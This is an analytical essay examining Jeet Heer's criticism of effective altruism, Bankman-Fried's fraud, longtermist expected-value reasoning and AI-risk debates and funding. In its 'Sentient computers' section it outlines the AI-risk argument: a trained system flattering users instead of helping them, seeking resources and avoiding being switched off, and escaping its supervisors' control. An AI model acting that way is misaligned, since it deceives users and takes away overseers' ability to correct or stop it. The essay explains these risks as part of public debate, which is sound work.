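According to Heer, anyone familiar with human history would see what is wrong with trusting the rich. Bankman-Fried did not have that familiarity. He told an interviewer for the venture capital firm Sequoia that "if you wrote a book, you fucked up" and should have written a six-paragraph blog post. Although the remark is good evidence about Bankman-Fried, it is poor evidence about a movement led by philosophers who write books. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, for example, discusses at length the campaign to abolish slavery and how easily it might have failed.

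Other critics, such as Eric Schliesser, have made the point about history more carefully. In *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* (2022), Schliesser, who describes himself as a fan of EA and a critic of longtermism, argues that utilitarians rarely study the disasters their own tradition contributed to, such as coercive eugenics. When they do, he says, they blame misguided followers or false information and never ask whether the theory itself is dangerous in practice. A reader replied in the comments that people only know eugenics was a disaster because it made so many lives worse, which is a utilitarian reason. This reply defends utilitarianism as a way of judging results, but it doesn't address Schliesser's worry about what happens when people use it to decide what to do.

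Noah searched the EA forum and found five posts on economic inequality, 39 on blockchain and 205 on the welfare of wild animals. The count is a crude measure of concern about inequality, since the movement does something about inequality when it sends money from rich countries to very poor ones, even if its members don't write about it. Noah's better example is Bankman-Fried, who warned that a proposed tax on billionaires could do "hugely negative collateral damage" while promising to give away almost everything he made.

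Crary goes further, arguing that EA's method can't detect injustice at all. She says effective altruists add up well-being from a detached standpoint, but understanding a wrong such as racial oppression requires knowing its history and the institutions that keep it going. She considers the reply that effective altruists could study social movements as well as bed nets, and rejects it because the detached standpoint would still distort what they saw.

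This seems too strong. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz funds, has paid for campaigns to change American criminal justice and housing law. Its staff could not have chosen those campaigns without some idea of how institutions do harm. Crary could fairly answer that the campaigns seek reforms within the existing order, which is what she would expect billionaires to pay for.

Heer ends by quoting Anderson, who called utilitarianism a "militant, single-minded creed of capital accumulation and cultural nihilism". Heer thinks this is unfair to the early utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill but says it describes Bankman-Fried perfectly. The phrase comes from *Origins of the Present Crisis* (1964), Anderson's New Left Review essay on why Britain never had a successful socialist movement. Anderson was writing about the factory owners of the early nineteenth century. He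 says utilitarianism was their creed while Britain industrialised, but it never became the outlook of the whole ruling class because it was too nakedly materialist to supply a culture.

Bentham needs Heer's defence, but John Stuart Mill hardly does, since Anderson places Mill with the liberals, who he says softened the doctrine. Later in the essay, Anderson names Bentham and Mill's father, James, as ancestors of the Fabians, the gradualist reformers who shaped the Labour Party. He accuses the Fabians of mistaking influence for power, admiring bureaucracy and barely hiding their contempt for equality. Heer could have made better use of that passage, because his real quarrel is with technocrats who like being close to power.

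Anderson's history also had critics on the left. In *The Peculiarities of the English* (1965), E. P. Thompson replied that the period's distinctive capitalist doctrine was Adam Smith's political economy, which farmers and landlords adopted before mill owners did. Whoever is right, a sentence about Victorian manufacturers works as an insult but isn't evidence of how effective altruists choose their causes.

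### Sincerity and blame

Heer's portrait of Bankman-Fried as a cynic weakens his case against the movement. If Bankman-Fried only pretended to hold EA's beliefs, he might have committed the same fraud while pretending to care about something else, such as opera. If he was partly sincere, Heer would still need to show that his sincere beliefs led him to steal.

MacAskill responded in November 2022 that if Bankman-Fried had deceived customers, he was "not acting in accordance with the principles of effective altruism". MacAskill had already warned in *What We Owe the Future* that calculations which seem to justify harming people for a good end are almost never right in practice. He also admitted that worries about people misusing EA's ideas had once "seemed speculative and unlikely" to him.

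Schliesser wrote that by making the issue Bankman-Fried's integrity, MacAskill avoided asking what was wrong with the theory. He also noted that MacAskill didn't mention having advised Bankman-Fried to earn to give. The criticism is fair about the thread Schliesser was reading. But when critics claim that the doctrine recommends a crime, a written warning against that crime is some evidence against their claim.

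In 2024 MacAskill returned to the subject in podcasts and a long post on the EA forum. He doubted that Bankman-Fried had calculated that fraud would do the most good. He drew on the work of Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who interviewed white-collar criminals and found that they seldom weighed the pros and cons before breaking the law. If that is what happened at FTX, we can learn little about consequentialism from the fraud, whether or not Bankman-Fried believed in it. MacAskill also has an interest in this explanation, because it shifts blame away from effective altruism, which he helped found.

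Heer could avoid the argument about sincerity by making a claim about incentives. EA gave an ambitious trader a moral reason to get rich and a good reputation while he did it. It also gave the organisations that depended on him a reason not to look too closely. This holds whether he was a believer or a fraud from the start. Táíwò and Stein make a similar argument when they say that Bankman-Fried's image as an altruist helped him attract investors. They also point to Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, who says he will give away 99% of his fortune before he dies but is keeping it for now so that he can give more later. Zhao is not a leading effective altruist, but his example shows that this reasoning is convenient for anyone who wants to keep a fortune.

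Some evidence supports this version. In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in Time that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried at Alameda had warned prominent effective altruists, including MacAskill, about his conduct years before FTX failed. The warnings were not about the later theft of customer deposits, but a movement with less to gain from him might still have distanced itself from him.

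Museums, universities and political parties are also lenient with their donors, so these incentives don't set EA apart. Earning to give is more distinctive. MacAskill advised a student to make money and his movement came to rely on that money, whereas museums court people who are already rich. But to argue this, Heer would have to give up his original claim about EA's ethos, because organisations can defer to a donor out of need even if nobody in them believes that the rich know best.

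## What has Heer said about longtermism and AI risk?

Heer has published almost nothing on longtermism. He has said more about AI, though it is not one of his main subjects. The Nation's page for his podcast, *The Time of Monsters*, lists ten episodes from March to June 2026, and judging by their titles, none is about AI. His comments appear in a podcast description, one sentence of the FTX column, an interview about science fiction, and two later columns.

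### The Klion episode and *Dune*

In his description of the 2022 episode with Klion for The Nation, Heer lists longtermism and "the dangers of plutocratic philanthropy" among the subjects and accuses writers like Yglesias of "whitewashing" Bankman-Fried. He says he and Klion also asked whether Frank Herbert's 1965 novel *Dune* is an example of longtermism. He doesn't report what he or Klion said about these subjects, so the description is evidence of his interests and general hostility but not of any argument.

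The question makes more sense for the sequels. In the first book, Paul Atreides, the product of a long breeding programme, learns to see possible futures and takes the throne of a galactic empire. His son, Leto II, foresees that humanity will die out unless someone changes its course. In *Children of Dune* (1976) and *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto merges with the larvae of giant sandworms, which lets him live for millennia, and rules as a tyrant for about 3,500 years. He deliberately oppresses his subjects, hoarding the drug that makes interstellar travel possible and keeping most people on their home planets. He also breeds humans whom no prophet can foresee. After his death, people flee in every direction, spreading too widely for any one ruler or disaster to reach them all.

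Leto's plan looks like longtermism taken to an extreme, since he makes hundreds of generations suffer so that far more can exist. But longtermists can only guess at the future, which Leto can see. MacAskill would also reject Leto's method. In *What We Owe the Future*, he compares history to molten glass that people can shape only until it hardens, and one of his main fears is that it will harden around the values of a single regime.

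Heer gave his own reading of Herbert in an interview with the podcaster Matthew Sheffield, recorded soon after Elon Musk shifted SpaceX's focus from Mars to a moon base. According to the rough, machine-made transcript Sheffield published in *Why big tech billionaires are trying to make dystopian science fiction*, Heer said *Dune* came out of a magazine tradition of fascination with the creation of a superman. He thinks Herbert meant the superman to bring catastrophe, most clearly in the sequels. On that reading, *Dune* is a warning to longtermists, not an example of their thinking. This reading fits Paul better than Leto, though, because Leto's horrible plan works.

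### The calculation

Longtermists use expected value where Leto uses prophecy. In their 2021 paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. A $100 gift is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it would lower the chance by one in a trillion. The gift's value then depends on how many people would live if humanity survived.

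| Assumed number of future lives | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (most restricted estimate) | 100 |

If malaria nets prevent one death per $5,000, spending $100 on them saves a fiftieth of a life on average. Even on the most restricted estimate, spending the same amount on AI work does 5,000 times as much good.

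Some longtermists use even larger numbers. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, The New Republic's hostile review of MacAskill's book, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. The reviewer explains this by a 1% chance of "quadrillions" of future people. That can't be right, because a 1% chance of one quadrillion people would make such a small cut worth about a ten-millionth of a life. Bostrom was counting simulated minds, enough for 10⁵⁴ years of life. The same cut in risk can be worth almost nothing or more than the lives of everyone now alive, depending on the guess about who will exist.

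The figure of 0.001 percentage points is a weaker part of the calculation than the number of future lives, because Greaves and MacAskill only suppose it and nobody has a way to measure it. The spending could also make things worse. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely. OpenAI later became one of the companies racing to build the most powerful systems. If the grant sped up that race, it may have raised the risk, and the calculation would multiply that harm by the same enormous number of future lives.

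A longtermist can reply that being unsure of an effect is no reason to count it as zero. Donors can pay for research into what helps, or keep their money until they know more. And choosing malaria nets doesn't avoid this uncertainty, since saving a child also changes the distant future in ways nobody can predict. This is a decent reply, but it supports looking for better evidence more than it supports any particular grant.

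The case for reducing AI risk doesn't depend on future people, so someone who thinks longtermism is nonsense can still worry about AI if they believe the danger is real and money can reduce it. If $1 billion lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save, in expectation, 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today, at $12,500 each. That costs more per life than malaria nets, but much less than most safety spending by rich governments.

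Heer could have found better support for his worry about plutocratic philanthropy in Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, which The New Republic's reviewer quotes. Beckstead reasoned that because rich countries produce more innovation, "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. That condition doesn't hold in practice, since lives cost far less to save in poor countries. The passage is not advice to donors, but Beckstead later ran Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.

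### "Sentient computers"

In the November 2022 column, Heer discusses AI in one sentence, describing the danger that worries effective altruists as "sentient computers". The usual argument for AI risk doesn't involve sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain.

The argument starts with training, in which engineers repeatedly adjust an AI to do more of what scores well instead of writing its goals line by line. What scores well may differ from what they want. An AI trained to make users report satisfaction might learn to help them or to flatter them. Next, a system that pursues almost any goal over a long period will do better if it has more money and computing power and if nobody switches it off. Finally, if the system is much more capable than the people supervising it, they may not be able to stop it. It wouldn't need feelings to harm them, just as a chess program doesn't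 need feelings to win.

Each step is open to dispute. Training might instil goals well enough, or supervisors might catch the failures early. But evidence that machines have no feelings wouldn't settle any of these disputes.

Effective altruists also talk about sentient machines, which may explain the confusion. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, the critic Molly White ridicules the idea of helping "artificial sentient beings one thousand years from now". That concern is about people mistreating machines, and someone could hold it while thinking AI poses no danger to humans.

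Heer discussed machine consciousness again in the interview with Sheffield. He said he was "not an AI skeptic", but he doubted that machines were anywhere near consciousness or that current methods would lead there. He expected them to be "incredible servants", so for him the important question was whether their master would be a democratic society, which is his ideal, or a few plutocrats. That is a good question, but he reaches it by assuming that a machine without consciousness will do as it is told. AI-risk researchers reject that assumption and think such machines might end up under no one's control.

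### Thiel and the other billionaires

In a June 2025 column, *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, Heer (2025) instead describes AI as one of the ways plutocrats hope to escape from everyone else, along with cryonics, floating libertarian colonies and the settlement of Mars. The column responds to a New York Times interview in which Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes, but added that he also wanted radical solutions to problems such as death.

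Heer concludes that Thiel "and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one man's pause. His evidence about the others is that Jeff Bezos held an extravagant wedding in Venice and that Mark Zuckerberg had cut back his philanthropy, giving to scientific research instead of to poor people. The remark about Zuckerberg resembles a common complaint about longtermists, that they neglect people who need help now for the sake of distant benefits, but Heer doesn't mention EA or longtermism in the column.

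Thiel would have been a poor example of either. He once took an interest in Bostrom's work on existential risk, but he has since become one of the harshest critics of people who worry about it. He believes in a literal Antichrist who, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of his account, wins power by appealing to dangers such as climate change, nuclear war and AI. Heer reports that Thiel has cast the climate activist Greta Thunberg as this Antichrist. In lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, Thiel also cast Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, in that role.

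Thiel's hopes of escaping death belong to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance by living indefinitely. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies to critics who group transhumanism, effective altruism and several other movements under one acronym. The movements overlap, and Bostrom has belonged to more than one, but Thiel wants faster technology and fewer restraints on it, while most people who fear AI want the reverse.

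### Obedient machines

Heer's fullest discussion of AI risk came on 14 October 2026. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* (Heer, 2026) begins with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the month before and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, so Hubinger was talking about control. Heer, however, compares some of the researchers' scenarios to *The Terminator*, with an AI that "develops consciousness", wants to be free of humans and plots to kill them. This focus on consciousness gets the argument slightly wrong, as did his phrase "sentient computers" four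 years earlier.

He then cites two people who think the fear is hype. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump, accuses Anthropic of scaring politicians into rules that would protect it from competitors. The left-wing writer Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin that treating machines as if they had purposes hides the purposes of the people who own them. Heer calls this astute. Companies may well exploit the fear, but hype doesn't explain where it comes from. Coxon quit his job to denounce his employer, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about the danger years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

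Heer mainly argues that speculation about runaway AI "helps us avoid thinking about" AI that obeys its owners. His example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that Lavender produced kill lists. He also reported that the army tracked the people on them with other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", and bombed them at home with their families. Abraham and Rachel Szor have since made a documentary, *NAZA*, based partly on this reporting. *The language of extermination* (Kampmark, 2026) quotes the Israeli military as saying that the film gives "a distorted, misleading and disingenuous picture" of how it chooses targets.

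Other critics had made the same argument with different examples. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Both sets of harms are serious, but they don't show that the larger danger is imaginary. Heer would need to show that attention to one takes attention from the other, and he offers no evidence that it does. People who are frightened of AI in general could just as easily become more willing to restrict its use by armies and police.

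Lavender is also a less clear-cut example than Heer suggests. Abraham's sources told him that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving a target, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. If so, Heer is right to blame the people who set that policy. But the officers were also relying on a machine's judgement that they had no time to check, and AI-risk researchers fear that people supervising far more capable systems will do the same. A rule requiring proper checks would help with both problems.

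### Who pays, and who worries

When Heer wrote his FTX column, rich donors were already funding work on AI risk. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund listed AI first among its interests and gave $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. FTX entities gave the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million in 2022. That September, the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its views on AI. It estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control if AI matched human abilities by 2070. The prize offer was unusual for a donor and counts a little against Heer's picture of rich men who think they know best, although the fund's own staff set the question.

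Bankman-Fried's biggest bet on AI was the $500 million his companies invested in Anthropic in April 2022 for a stake of about 8%. That was more than three times what the Future Fund had committed to all its causes by that September. The FTX bankruptcy estate sold roughly two-thirds of the shares for $884 million in March 2024 and the rest soon afterwards for about $450 million. The proceeds went towards repaying creditors. Anthropic's value has since increased many times over.

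Philanthropic money for AI-risk work still comes from a small group of donors. Moskovitz's foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is probably the largest, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has supported the field since at least 2012. Anthropic's co-founders may come to matter more than either. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that goes to AI safety, researchers will depend on money from people whose company they are supposed to scrutinise. Some funding now comes from outside philanthropy, including from the British government, which runs its own AI Security Institute, and from AI companies' research budgets.

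The worry has spread much further than the funding. As recently as March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's interview with the AI-risk campaigner Nate Soares, introduced the subject as one that most people had dropped. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The bill has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

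Voters seem to share the concern. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Heer cites David Shor's figure that 64% of voters think such a threat is at least somewhat likely. In 2022, Heer had held Shor's affinity with Bankman-Fried against both men. With this much public concern, AI risk is no longer just a donors' cause, though polls can't show that the danger is real.

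Political alignments have also reversed since Heer accused Bankman-Fried of financing a "counterrevolution" against the Democratic left. Sanders, the best-known politician in that wing, now wants to ban the technology that Bankman-Fried's fund warned about. Heer's magazine also wants public control of AI. In *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity*, vanden Heuvel and Nichols (2026) ask whether billionaires or citizens and their elected representatives will decide what AI becomes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.
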